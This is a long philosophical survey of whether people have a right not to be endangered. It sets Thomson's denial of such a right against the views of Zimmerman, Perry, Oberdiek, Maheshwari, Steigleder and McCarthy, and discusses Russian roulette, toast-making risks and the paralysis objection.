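Thomson argues that playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong because it imposes a high risk of harm on him and nothing in the circumstances justifies imposing it. She thinks these facts explain why the act is wrong without appealing to any claim he has.

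The answer assumes that probabilities can affect whether an act is permissible, even when the likely result doesn't occur. Thomson gives an example in an earlier chapter. Suppose that kicking A will very probably save B's life, and that B will certainly die otherwise. You kick A, and B dies anyway. You infringed A's claim and did no good, but it still seems that you were permitted to kick A. Thomson admits that she knows of no good argument for or against this verdict, though we very naturally accept it. If a probable benefit can make an act permissible, she sees no reason to deny that a probable harm can make one impermissible.

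Thomson also faces the question of how high a risk must be to count as high, but she has a better reply than the defender of the High-Risk Thesis. On that thesis, people have claims only against high risks, so its defender must specify the level of risk at which claims begin. Thomson needs no cut-off, because whether an act is permissible depends on all the reasons for and against it, and danger can be a stronger or weaker reason. We can know that amusement doesn't justify a one in six chance of killing someone without knowing the smallest unacceptable risk.

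Her explanation doesn't apply to low-risk roulette because the risk is too small. According to Smith, Thomson suggested in another essay that this game is worse than making toast because of the player's intention, an idea that McCarthy takes up.

In the log case, by contrast, Thomson thinks D acted wrongly because throwing logs into the highway is illegal. She thinks C's chance of being harmed was too small to make the act wrong, even though he uses the highway every day. The law presumably exists partly because the danger to everyone would rise dramatically if people were generally free to dump debris there. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, D would have done nothing wrong by throwing a log into it, even if C chose to walk there daily.

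That comparison changes more than the law, because people who walk through a designated dump can expect to find logs. A fairer test would be an ordinary footpath in a place with no law about debris. Leaving a log where people are likely to trip over it still seems careless there, and Thomson's account gives no clear reason why it would be wrong.

### What the victim loses

Smith objects that a sleeper who survived a game of roulette would regard the game as a violation of her rights, not merely as something the player ought not to have done.

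Thomson can partly answer Smith's earlier point about defensive force. Before the player pulls the trigger, nobody knows whether the gun will fire, so a bystander who stops him may be preventing a killing. Killing the sleeper would infringe her claim, and Thomson allows probable benefits to justify acts. But this answer doesn't explain why the sleeper, once the danger has passed, has a complaint that the bystander lacks.

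Consent is also harder to explain if people have no claims against risk. An adult who freely agrees to take part in a dangerous stunt can make it permissible to expose him to the danger. When someone consents to being harmed, Thomson can say that he gives up his claim against the harm. The stunt performer would have no claim against the risk to give up, so she would need some other account of why his agreement matters.

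The loss may be greatest when many people benefit. Thomson thinks that nobody may kill one person to save billions from a minor headache. To explain this, she proposes, but doesn't insist on, the High-Threshold Thesis, on which infringing a claim is justified only if at least one person would gain enough to justify it by himself. Small gains to many people therefore don't add up to a justification. But the thesis applies only to acts that infringe claims. If playing roulette on a sleeper infringes no claim, the thesis doesn't stop the small pleasures of a vast audience from adding up to a justification for the game.

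Thomson could extend the same limit to acts that put people at a disadvantage. She could also say that the sleeper may waive the protection and the player owes her an apology. But the sleeper would then have almost everything a claim against risk would give her, and it would be hard to see what Thomson had gained by denying that the sleeper has one.

### The stove and the two senses of "ought"

Thomson had discussed a similar accident in "Imposing Risks" (1986), in which she turns on her stove and this causes her neighbour's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove.

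In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, Zimmerman (2006) argues that these verdicts cannot both be true. In the circumstances, she could not turn on the stove without causing the death, so if she ought not to have caused the death, it seems that she ought not to have turned on the stove.

Zimmerman accepts that the agent may turn on the stove, so he denies that she ought not to have caused the death. By 1990 Thomson's principles lead to the opposite conclusion. She says that B ought not to flip the switch in *day's end*, and her Means Principle implies that because the neighbour has a claim not to be killed, the neighbour also has a claim that the agent not turn on the stove.

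One way to keep both verdicts is to say that they use different senses of "ought". She ought not to have turned on the stove in the objective sense, which depends on all the facts, but she was permitted to in the evidence-relative sense, which depends on the evidence available to her. But Thomson denies that "ought" has these two senses, and Zimmerman also denies that it is ambiguous.

Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) distinguishes the evidence-relative "ought" from what a person believes she ought to do, using a case adapted from Frank Jackson. Jill is a physician with three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that drug B would be best, and the available evidence favours drug C. The objective view implies that she ought to give A, while Zimmerman's view implies that she ought to give C, even though she believes B would be best.

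A different version of the case gives the main reason for preferring evidence to facts. Littlejohn, in a critical notice of *Living with Uncertainty*, assigns numbers to the outcomes. Drug B will partly cure the patient, which is worth +40. One of the other two drugs will cure him completely, worth +50, and the other will kill him, worth −100, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If she thinks each equally likely to be the cure, choosing between them at random has an expected value of

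½ × 50 + ½ × (−100) = −25.

She should clearly give drug B. But she knows that B is not the best drug given all the facts, so it seems an objectivist must say that she ought not to give it. Bloggs's case doesn't raise this problem, because he sincerely thought that starving the baby was best.

Littlejohn doesn't think this settles the matter. An adviser who knows that drug A is the cure can truly say, "You should give drug A", and she seems to disagree with the doctor. That supports the objective view, much as the imagined warning to B did. Littlejohn also argues that a doctor can be uncertain what her evidence supports. In his example, a statistics professor will reliably identify the curative drug only if the doctor solves a probability problem. The doctor gives the correct answer, 75%, but isn't sure of her calculation. Her evidence may then favour the drug the professor names, although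 it seems reasonable for her to use a safer one. So an evidence-relative theory can also require an act that a careful person would avoid. Zimmerman revised his theory in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, after a different challenge from Holly Smith, but still held that evidence determines obligations.

### Has a lucky risk-taker infringed anything?

Zimmerman's view of "ought" leads him to reject the Harm Thesis and accept the Risk Thesis. Rights correspond to duties, so if another person's duties to you depend on their evidence, your rights against them do too. You can have a right that they not expose you to danger, judged by that evidence, but no separate right that they not in fact harm you.

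The two philosophers therefore disagree about accidents and about lucky escapes:

| Case | Does the agent infringe a claim, on Thomson's view? | Does the agent infringe a claim, on Zimmerman's view? |
|---|---|---|
| B flips the switch and unforeseeably burns A | Yes | No |
| A man plays roulette on a sleeper and the gun fires | Yes | Yes, by exposing her to the risk |
| A man plays roulette on a sleeper and the gun doesn't fire | No, though he acts wrongly | Yes |

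Zimmerman can say that the lucky player wronged the sleeper as soon as he pulled the trigger, whatever happened next. But his view also implies that the burned neighbour in *day's end* has no complaint against B. Littlejohn notes that, on this view, people who cause harm apparently owe compensation only if their acts were risky from their own point of view. This puts the agent's perspective ahead of the victim's, which is uncomfortable for a theory of rights.

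Thomson's position makes it hard to defend even the claim that the lucky player acted wrongly. If the cylinder has stopped at an empty chamber, then given all the facts, pulling the trigger will not hurt anyone. Thomson can call the act wrong only if its probability of causing death is still one in six, which requires ignoring where the bullet is.

But she does take hidden facts into account in *day's end (no harm)*. In that case F flips his switch and causes the same flash next door, but his neighbour happens not to be in its path. Thomson says that if the coincidences were already in place, F imposed a high risk on his neighbour, although nobody could have known it. She accepts that F acted wrongly, and thinks we resist saying so only because we assume that wrongdoing requires fault. If hidden facts about the wiring can make the risk F imposes high, hidden facts about the cylinder should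 also be able to make the risk the roulette player imposes zero.

Thomson could answer that the player's act began when he spun the cylinder, before it had settled. Or she could restrict her verdict to devices whose result is still open when the player acts, such as her example of a device that spins a roulette wheel when someone presses a button and fires a bullet if the ball lands on 23. But it would be strange if playing with that device were wrong and pulling the trigger of a revolver whose cylinder someone else had already spun were not, since in both cases the player doesn't know whether he is about to kill somebody.

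This suggests that evidence should determine whether someone has wrongly endangered another person, even if the facts determine whether he has wrongly harmed them. A theory could accept both claims, but it would then have to explain what B owes A when B's evidence indicates that the switch is safe but it will in fact burn A.

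## Arguments that people do have a right not to be endangered

Zimmerman accepts a right against risk because he thinks all rights depend on evidence. Someone who doesn't share that view needs another reason to think the lucky roulette player infringed one of the sleeper's claims. Smith says many philosophers accept a right against risk, but they defend it on quite different grounds.

### Infringing a right without doing harm

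Thomson denied that endangering people harms them. Some philosophers disagree and think that imposing a risk is wrong because the risk is itself a harm. Maheshwari (2021) calls this the Harm View in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*. A right against risk doesn't depend on the Harm View, because trespass shows that people can infringe rights without harming anyone. Suppose a stranger lets himself into your flat while you are on holiday, sleeps on the sofa for an hour and leaves everything as he found it. You never find out and are no worse off, but you had a right that he stay out. Likewise, a surgeon who lets students practise an examination on an anaesthetised patient without her consent infringes her rights, even if the students are careful and she never learns of it. Thomson would agree, since she holds that people have a claim against bodily intrusion whether or not it hurts.

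But the trespass cases show only that such a right is possible. The stranger enters your flat and the students touch the patient, but nothing touches the sleeper when the gun fails to fire. The player may be trespassing in the sleeper's bedroom, but he would act just as wrongly if he aimed through her window from across the street.

A good argument for the right should also explain how stringent it is. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, notes that on many theories the stringency of a right depends on how much harm its holder would suffer if someone did not respect it, which is why your right against torture is more stringent than your right against a slap. The sleeper suffers no harm, yet her right against the player seems far more stringent than your right that the stranger keep off your sofa.

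### The argument from force and punishment

Smith's observations about roulette suggest the following argument:

1. The sleeper or a bystander may use serious force to stop the player, and a court may punish him afterwards.
2. People may do these things only to someone who infringes another person's right or is about to.
3. If the gun doesn't fire, the only right of the sleeper's that the player could have infringed is a right not to be endangered.
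4. So the sleeper has a right not to be endangered.

The first premise is hard to deny, and Bowen adds that the player might not be permitted to fight back. People normally have a right not to be attacked, and may defend themselves against anyone who attacks them. If the player may not defend himself, he has apparently lost that right, and a natural explanation is that he was infringing someone else's right.

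Thomson replied to the objection about force that a bystander who doesn't know whether the gun will fire may be preventing a killing. We can test this reply by imagining a bystander who has seen the bullet stop in a different chamber. The player doesn't know this, so on his evidence he is still endangering the sleeper. If endangering her in that sense were enough to justify serious force, this bystander would be permitted to shoot the player in the arm. That seems impermissible, which suggests that the justification for force comes mostly from the possibility of preventing a death.

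Low-risk roulette is a hard case for both sides. A bystander who kills the player causes a certain death to avert a one in 600,000 chance of another. The hope of preventing a killing could hardly justify this. A right against risk doesn't obviously justify it either, since it would be wrong to kill the owner of a toaster that carried the same risk. If Smith is right that extreme force is still permissible here, something other than the size of the risk must justify it.

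The second premise is false of punishment. States punish people who forge banknotes, although a forger may not have infringed any particular person's claim. They may also punish a man who fires into an empty bed because he believes his enemy is asleep in it, even if the enemy is abroad. He is guilty of an attempt to kill. The roulette player isn't, because he wants amusement and not a death, but he is reckless, since he knows he may kill someone and goes ahead anyway. His recklessness seems enough to justify punishing him. It might also explain why he may not fight back, since he chose to create the emergency the bystander is responding to.

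So the argument is weaker than it first looks. The sleeper's power to forgive is better evidence for a right than the punishment is. If she finds out, she can forgive the player or refuse to, and a bystander can't do this for her. Recklessness doesn't explain her position, and nobody is in that position towards a forger whose notes never left his cellar.

Compensation provides no similar evidence, because the unharmed sleeper has lost nothing that money could replace. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses what we owe to people who suffer severe harm from risky but useful activities through no fault of their own. That question arises only after the harm has occurred.

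### Perry's doubts about the interest at stake

On the interest theory of rights, which Joseph Raz developed, a person has a right when some interest of hers is important enough to put other people under a duty. Stephen Perry accepts this theory, but his view of risk makes it hard to find an interest that the sleeper's right would protect.

In his workplace toxin example, a worker who lacks the bodily traits that let the toxin cause disease loses nothing by breathing it, so it is unclear which of the worker's interests the employer has set back.

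Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right. He argues that people's core interests in not suffering harm matter so much that people also have secondary interests in not being exposed to danger, and that these support secondary rights. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek replied that Perry had not shown these interests to be strong enough to impose duties on others. Steigleder adds that if the toxin can affect only some of the workers, Perry needs to explain how it threatens the core rights of all of them.

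An example that Bowen uses against the Harm View also raises a problem for Perry. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he doesn't go skiing, so the snow does him no good. People seem to want safety in a similar way, as a means of avoiding harm. If the harm never comes, it is hard to see how merely being unsafe made their lives worse.

To support this, Bowen imagines a woman who doesn't mind whether she suffers some harm, because she would receive full compensation for it. It would look very odd if she still objected to a mere risk of that harm for reasons other than anxiety or a general dislike of risk.

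Perry later qualified his view in response to Railton, who had pointed out that a toxin may leave hidden changes in a person's body that cause disease only if something else happens later. Someone with these changes is more vulnerable, even if he never falls ill. This is a good reply for many kinds of pollution, but it doesn't apply to the sleeper, since an empty chamber leaves no trace in her body.

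Perry also questions whether the risk-imposer is active and the victim passive. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he points out that the victim helps to create the risk by being where she is. Steigleder answers that people are often entitled to be where they are, as the sleeper is entitled to be in her own bed. That seems right, though it means we cannot tell who imposed a risk on whom without already knowing something about their rights.

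### Oberdiek's argument from autonomy

Oberdiek looks for an interest that risk sets back even when no harm follows. He developed his argument in two articles, from 2009 and 2012, and in the book *Imposing risk* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. To live autonomously, a person needs an adequate range of worthwhile options.
2. Exposing her to a risk takes safe options away from her, even if she never knows about it or comes to harm.
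3. Her interest in keeping those options is important enough to put others under a duty.
4. So she has a right that others not expose her to risks of this kind.

The first premise comes from Raz. Oberdiek supports the second by comparing risks to hidden traps. If someone sets a trap to your left and another straight ahead, you have fewer safe places to step, whether or not you were going to step in either direction. In another of his examples, every red car of a certain model explodes in use, while the blue ones are safe. A buyer cannot safely choose a red one, whatever he believes about it. Oberdiek concedes that a risk like this may not affect a person's experience or body, but he thinks it affects her "normative life", which includes the options she can acceptably take.

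Suppose a buyer always wanted a blue car, buys one and never hears about the explosions. The red cars made no difference to his choice, so he may seem to have lost nothing. Bowen points out that on some theories autonomy depends only on how a person reaches a decision, and this buyer decided freely. Oberdiek reasonably replies that a man locked in a room he has no wish to leave is less free than he would be with the door open, even if he never tries the handle. So the argument can hold even when the victim is unaware of the risk and would have done the same anyway, provided the risk really has removed an option.

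In other cases it is doubtful that the risk removes any option. A review in Jotwell (2013), a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, objected that saying risk "limits" options is doubly metaphorical. Steigleder asks which options the toxin closes off for workers it cannot make ill. Bowen asks the same about Russian roulette played on a sleeping woman. She isn't choosing anything while the player holds the gun. Perhaps he takes away her option of sleeping safely in her own bed, but that would be a strange explanation of why pulling the trigger is wrong. He also risks ending all her future choices, but she still has all of them when she wakes up.

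Bowen also mentions babies and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. They may have no autonomy to lose, but it is clearly wrong to play roulette on them.

The third premise has a more basic problem, which Steigleder illustrates with an example. Workers dig holes in the pavement that you use every day, so you have to walk round them or cross the road. You now have fewer options, but no serious complaint if the holes are easy to see and there is a safe way past. You would have one if the workers hid the holes, because you might fall in. Danger seems to matter more here than the number of routes. The same objection applies to the political philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti, who drops Raz's idea of autonomy and says that risk is wrong because it reduces a person's options.

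In the 2017 book, Oberdiek defines risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would use. This makes the comparison with traps harder to defend, because if the evidence suggests a trap on the path but there isn't one, the path is in fact open. The article *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* objects that subjective risks of this kind do no harm. Oberdiek might say that a reasonable person could not accept a path that seemed so dangerous. But a victim who never learns of the risk may have no evidence of danger, so the path looks as good to her as any other.

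Oberdiek also says that someone who imposes a risk on another person claims an authority over her life that isn't his. This idea fits roulette better, because the player treats the sleeper's life as something he may gamble with, regardless of how this affects her options.

### Risk as domination

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, centre their account on this kind of power. They start from a republican theory of freedom, mainly Philip Pettit's. On this theory, a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. One person dominates another when he has arbitrary power to interfere with her choices, meaning power that he can use at will and with impunity.

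In March 2020, for example, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had not told them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the rooms they cleaned. Amazon had taken care to inform and protect its technical and financial staff. Ms Carrion, who faced a similar situation at Citigroup but was not infected, said that she would not have gone to work if she had known about the risk.

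Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that dominating people wrongs them even if no injury results. In their view, Ms Carrion's employers dominated her. They had arbitrary power over whether she could work safely, and she depended on them because she might lose her job if she refused. So they wronged her by exposing her to the virus, although she stayed healthy. Domination, on this account, doesn't require the parties to be unequal in general. Two drunk drivers can dominate each other if each puts the other's life at his own mercy.

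An obvious objection is that Ms Carrion's employers already dominated her before the epidemic, so the wrong lies in the employment relationship and not in the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that an employer who controls a cleaner's hours may not yet control whether her workplace endangers her health, and that exposing her to infection can extend his power to this as well. The reply is plausible, but an employer who had the same power and never used it would also dominate her. So the account explains why she needs protection in future better than it explains what was wrong with sending her into those rooms.

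Roulette also fits the theory awkwardly. In a town with good police, the player will probably go to prison, so he doesn't act with impunity, but that hardly lessens the wrong he did to the sleeper. Since domination comes in degrees, Maheshwari and Nyholm could say that he dominates her briefly, as a mugger dominates someone at gunpoint. But a careful driver also has some momentary power over pedestrians. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that even driving and playing frisbee in a park may involve some domination, but they say the benefits often outweigh it.

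They also admit that domination doesn't naturally explain why it is wrong to smoke in a small flat with one's children, or to play roulette on a sleeping dog. Pettit intended his theory for relations between adults. They suggest that such acts may be wrong for other reasons, perhaps because they breach a duty of care. This seems sensible, but then domination cannot support a general right against risk. It might still explain why some risks are worse than others of the same size. Ms Carrion had more to complain about than a cleaner who had helped to set the safety rules and could refuse a shift. Offering her money afterwards would not change her employers' power over her.

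### From a right against harm to a right against risk

Steigleder does not look for a separate interest or a special relationship. He borrows his starting point from Kant and Gewirth, who held that anyone who acts must, on pain of contradiction, claim certain things for herself and grant the same to everyone else. These are the things a person needs in order to lead a self-determined life. His argument can be set out like this:

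1. Everyone has rights to the things a person needs in order to act, such as life and health, and others have a duty not to damage them.
2. Exposing someone to danger makes it more likely that an agent will break this duty.
3. So if we consider only the person in danger, her right not to be harmed implies a right not to be exposed to the risk of harm.
4. But the agent has rights too, and a duty never to endanger anyone would severely restrict what he may do.
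5. So everyone has a right that others not expose her to a risk of relevant harm *without sufficient reason*.

This gives Steigleder an answer to Perry. Nobody knows which workers are vulnerable to the toxin, so the employer has to treat them all as endangered. To show that this kind of danger is enough to make an act wrong, Steigleder imagines a man who finds a pistol on a table and doesn't know whether it is loaded. He points it at his companion and pulls the trigger, and the magazine turns out to be empty. Given all the facts, the companion was never in danger. But a reasonable person would have had to assume that the gun might be loaded, so Steigleder considers the act wrong, even if the companion didn't notice.

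The first premise is controversial if it depends on Gewirth's proof, since a person can need something without having a right to it. Steigleder sets the proof aside and tries to make his theory compatible with other theories. This is an advantage, because anyone who already accepts a right not to be harmed can use the rest of the argument.

The doubtful step is from the second premise to the third, because making it more likely that you will break a duty is different from breaking it. Suppose I owe you $1,000 on Friday. On Wednesday I bet the money on a horse, and it wins, so I pay you on time. I made it more likely that I would fail to pay, but you received everything you had a right to. Thomson could say the same about the sleeper, who had a right not to be killed and was not killed.

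One reply is that the example seems harmless because so little is at stake. If you needed the $1,000 on Friday for an operation that would save your life, and I knew this, you could reasonably feel that I had wronged you by placing the bet. This suggests that some duties also limit the risks we may take with what we owe, at least when failure would be grave. But this reply appeals to intuition, and someone who agrees with Thomson may conclude only that the bet was wrong, not that it violated your rights.

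Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, gives another argument for the link between harm and risk. If you ask people why it was wrong to play Russian roulette on someone, they will probably say that the player could have killed him. Risking an act also tends to be more wrong the more wrong the act is. Other things being equal, it is worse to risk killing someone than to risk bruising him. She concludes that risking an act is wrong because the act is wrong, even when by luck it never happens.

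Maheshwari's view is close to that of Tom Parr and Adam Slavny, who say that risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act wrong. She objects that this doesn't work for intentions. Suppose a killing is wrong partly because the killer intends it. A player who already intends to kill doesn't make that intention any more likely by pulling the trigger. She therefore appeals to the general fact that killing is wrong. She doesn't think this rules out the other accounts, since an act can be wrong both because it might kill someone and because it reduces that person's freedom.

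This explanation helps account for the stringency of these rights. Neither roulette nor a harmless nap on the sofa does any damage, but the right against roulette is much stronger because death is such a grave harm. The explanation also covers babies, who can die even if they have no autonomy to lose.

But Maheshwari explains why risking is wrong, and Thomson could accept most of this explanation without accepting a right. To establish a right, we must add that killing wrongs the victim in particular, and that risking her death wrongs her too. This seems natural. If the player should leave the gun alone because the sleeper has a claim to her life, then by ignoring that reason he ignores something he owes her. Maheshwari notes that McCarthy and Bowen both base a right against risk on the interest in not being harmed. If they are right, the sleeper's complaint doesn't require the separate interest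 that Perry and Oberdiek were looking for.

The same reasoning applies to the man making toast, who might also kill his neighbour. If the neighbour's claim to his life also gives him a claim against the risk of a fatal fire, then making toast violates the neighbour's rights unless Steigleder's phrase "without sufficient reason" exempts it.

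## The objection that a right against risk forbids almost everything

The problem with toast is quite general. Driving to work, lighting a stove and coughing on a bus each add slightly to somebody's chance of injury or death, and a right against every such addition seems to forbid them all. Philosophers call this the paralysis objection:

1. Everyone has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them without their consent.
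2. Nearly every act imposes some risk of harm on somebody who has not consented to it.
3. It is impermissible to infringe a right.
4. So nearly every act is impermissible.

Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a premise. Thomson denies that there is any right against risk. Other philosophers limit the right to risks above some threshold or, in Steigleder's case, to risks imposed without sufficient reason. Smith proposes to measure risk by something other than probability, which lets him question whether making toast imposes the relevant kind of risk. McCarthy and Hansson deny that infringing a right is always impermissible, Hansson because he thinks a fair exchange of risks can override the right.

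Choosing to live near others also doesn't show that people consent to ordinary risks. Hardly anybody can live out of range of stoves and cars, and people can live with an arrangement they cannot refuse without having agreed to it.

The objection is strongest if rights are absolute and a right against a risk is just as strong as the right against the harm itself. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a research project outline from Stockholm University, attributes both assumptions to Nozick. Together they imply that imposing a one in a billion risk of death on your neighbour is forbidden as strictly as killing him.

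### Rights that other people's needs can outweigh

McCarthy rejects both assumptions but keeps the Risk Thesis. His main example resembles Thomson's locked box. You are away on holiday, and I suddenly need a small amount of a drug that you own plenty of to save my life. I may take what I need even though you have a right that I not take it, so it is sometimes permissible to infringe a right.

I may not take the drug, however, if it would give me only a little pleasure, as a glass of wine would, or if you need it to save your own life. Following Thomson, McCarthy concludes that infringing a right is permissible, roughly, if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He thinks the good must probably be much greater than the burden. He also allows that at least one person may have to gain more than the right-holder loses, and that some burdens may be too great for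 any amount of good to justify.

The burden a risk imposes is its expected harm, so the greater the expected harm, the more good is needed to justify the risk. An ordinary drive needs very little good to justify it. Speeding usually does too little good, but it may be permissible on the way to hospital with a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is normally wrong whatever good it does.

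This answers the paralysis objection, but it doesn't show that the Risk Thesis is true. McCarthy points out that two people could agree about what everyone may do in every situation and still disagree about which rights people have, because they disagree about which rights best explain those verdicts. McCarthy can therefore accept most of Thomson's verdicts and argue that a right against risk explains them better.

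A right against risk helps explain why consent matters. A researcher may expose a willing volunteer to radiation, but not an unwilling one. On McCarthy's view, only consent or a large enough benefit could make the exposure permissible, and the experiment does too little good. Thomson had trouble explaining why a stunt performer's agreement matters. On McCarthy's view, the performer has a right against risk that agreeing waives. McCarthy holds that people should normally seek consent before infringing a right, even when they have good reason to infringe it, but not when asking would be too burdensome. Nozick's driver therefore need not ask everyone they pass.

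McCarthy goes further and denies that there is a separate right against harm. Someone who knowingly harms you imposes a risk with a probability of one, so the right against risk already covers the act. If you had both rights, a driver who injured you would seem to owe you compensation twice.

These explanations depend heavily on the word "sufficiently". McCarthy admits that he leaves a lot to intuition, including how much good justifies a given infringement. The theory's fit with our verdicts is less impressive if we may adjust that amount to suit each one. He does show, however, that a right against risk need not lead to paralysis.

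### Whether a wish for toast makes rights cheap

Toast is a harder case than the drug because so little depends on it. Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for less than someone's preference for toast over bread. Philosophers call this the cheapening of rights, and it supports a version of the paralysis objection that doesn't assume absolute rights:

1. Making toast infringes the neighbours' rights.
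2. Nobody may infringe a right merely for the sake of pleasure.
3. Making toast often has no benefit except a small pleasure.
4. So making toast is often impermissible.

Someone can accept the second premise and still think that I may take your drug to save my life. The premise resembles Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights are "trumps", which defeat some kinds of reason however many there are. Smith also relies on the premise when he takes the fact that no amount of pleasure could justify Russian roulette as a sign that the game infringes a right. McCarthy cannot use that test, because pleasure can justify making toast, which he counts as infringing a right.

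McCarthy suspects that people reject the idea of trivial infringements only because they still half believe that rights are absolute. Recognising so many rights could weaken people's respect for them, but he thinks it might strengthen that respect instead, since we don't take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough. In any case, he is proposing a philosophical explanation, not a way of talking in public debate.

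A better answer is that some ways of infringing a right need much less justification than others. Suppose again that we value a death at $10 million, and that an act must do at least ten times as much good as the expected harm it imposes. If making toast has a one in a billion chance of killing B, the expected harm is one cent, so the toast must be worth at least ten cents to A. The same rule forbids killing one person to save five, since saving five does only five times as much good as the killing does harm. Similarly, your right over your garden covers both a child who runs in to fetch a ball and a developer who wants to build there. The child's game seems a good enough reason for a few seconds on the grass, but the developer needs a better one.

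A right usually gives its holder some control over what others do, but B's right against tiny risks seems to give him none. If you have told the child to stay out of the garden, she ought normally to stay out, whereas A may keep making toast even if B tells A to stop. McCarthy can consistently reply that B's refusal carries very little weight because so little is at stake for B, but this makes the right look like just one factor in a calculation.

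Low-risk roulette is a more serious problem for the calculation. Its one in 600,000 chance of death gives an expected harm of about $17. By the rule above, A may play if the game is worth $170 to him, so a rich man who would pay $200 for the thrill would do nothing wrong by playing.

McCarthy replies that intentions may matter too. A man who plays roulette on someone intends to endanger her, while a driver merely foresees that he will endanger people, and an intentional infringement is harder to justify. Smith answers with a case in which A's toaster is broken and a third party offers him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on B. A only wants toast and has no wish to endanger anybody, but he acts hardly any better than if he played for fun.

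McCarthy could say that A still intends the danger as a means, since the third party is asking for it. But Smith also imagines a case in which A uses his toaster solely to endanger B. It still seems wrong to stop A with the serious force that would be permissible if he were holding a gun. So intentions don't appear to explain the difference between the two activities.

The Stockholm University project raises another problem for McCarthy's measure. If rights protect people's interests, how much each person minds being at risk seems relevant, and a cautious person may reasonably reject a gamble that a calculation of expected harm favours. The project therefore proposes that the strength of a right should vary with its holder's attitude to risk. This respects people's differences but might revive the paralysis objection, because a very timid neighbour could have a strong right against even tiny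 risks, such as the risk from someone making toast. A defender would have to say which fears are too unreasonable to count, and would then no longer rely only on what people want.

### A debt for every slice

In the drug case, I must pay you afterwards for what I took, and McCarthy treats this debt as evidence that I infringed a right. If infringements generally create such debts, A owes his neighbours something whenever he makes toast. Critics argue that paralysis then returns in another form, because even if each act is permissible, nobody could find everyone he had endangered, work out what each was owed and pay them all. Thomson had already held that we don't owe people compensation merely for having endangered them, and she counted this against the Risk Thesis.

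McCarthy replies that there are two ways to compensate someone for bearing a risk. Suppose I impose on you a one in ten chance of losing $100. I could pay you $10 now, or I could guarantee to pay you $100 if you suffer the loss. He says the guarantee fully compensates you, setting aside any fear the risk causes, because you end up no worse off whatever happens. It also avoids most of the costs that Nozick expected from paying everyone exposed to a risk. For a one in ten thousand risk, paying people up front would require ten thousand times as many transactions in the long run as the guarantee would.

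A guarantee can be worth having even if you never use it, just as fire insurance is worth having in a year without a fire. So the critic's possible objection that most of the people exposed never receive anything is not decisive if the guarantor will honour the guarantee and can afford to.

The guarantee fails when the harm is death because, as Nozick pointed out, paying a victim's estate does not compensate the victim. Nozick's suggestion that people sell such claims in advance would bring back the cost of pricing small risks. McCarthy's rule therefore works well for dented cars and broken arms, but not for the main danger in the toast case.

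A common fund might help. If everyone who imposes risks pays into it, victims can collect even when the person who hurt them is bankrupt or has disappeared. The fund can also pay people before any harm occurs, while they are still alive to receive the money. Suppose that each of 10,000 drivers imposes a total expected harm of $50 a year on a town's 20,000 residents. A $50 levy on each driver raises $500,000, enough to pay every resident $25, and nobody needs to know which driver endangered which resident. Where neighbours impose equal risks on each other, their debts cancel.

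Equal payments would be unfair to someone who lives beside the busiest road, though the town could pay him more. The main difficulty is that a fund helps only where one exists, and there is none for the risks of making toast. If A may make toast only once he has a way of paying, he will have to wait until somebody sets one up.

McCarthy's treatment of consent suggests a reply to this objection. If people need not seek consent when doing so would be unduly onerous, perhaps they need not pay a one-cent debt when finding the creditor would cost several dollars. This would let people carry on with ordinary activities, but it would also weaken his case for the right. He relied partly on the debt as evidence that taking the drug infringes a right, and there would be no such evidence that making toast infringes one.

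### MacAskill and Mogensen on unforeseeable harm

A different argument with a similar name makes no assumption about a right against risk. The philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, start from the ordinary non-consequentialist view that doing harm is especially hard to justify. They argue that this view implies that people should do as little as possible. They don't recommend this, but think that it gives non-consequentialists a reason to revise their theories. In outline:

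1. Almost anything you do affects who will exist in the future, and so leads to a great many harms and benefits that you cannot foresee.
2. You have no more reason to expect these harms and benefits if you act than if you do nothing.
3. Harms that result from your acting are harms you do, while harms that occur because you did nothing are usually harms you merely allow.
4. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm.
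5. The reasons to provide a benefit are no stronger than the reasons to allow an equal benefit.
6. So the unforeseeable effects give you more reason to do nothing than to act.
7. These effects matter much more than the foreseeable ones.
8. So you should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that driving to the supermarket can change who is born. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom may conceive a child that day, and even a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. Anyone born as a result will go on to affect other people, including when those people have children. Some of the new people will cause fatal car accidents, while other accidents will not happen because the people who would have caused them were never born. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that not every drive changes who is born, but think a significant chance is enough for their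 argument.

To show that benefits don't simply cancel harms, they imagine a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you get $1, and you will either save a life or kill someone, depending on whether the total is below average. You don't know how many sides the dice have. Suppose the two results are equally likely, and that killing someone counts ten times as heavily as saving someone. The expected value of rolling, leaving aside the dollar, is

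½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5.

A non-consequentialist should not roll the dice. But the example makes the shopping trip look worse than it is. If you don't roll, the dice kill nobody, whereas if you stay at home, about as many people may die in future accidents as if you had gone shopping, though they will be different people.

The argument therefore depends on the difference between doing and allowing. It also depends on the fifth step, because if providing a benefit were better than allowing one by as much as doing harm is worse than allowing it, the two differences could cancel. MacAskill and Mogensen support this step with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people you cannot reach. It seems clear that you should let the other person use it.

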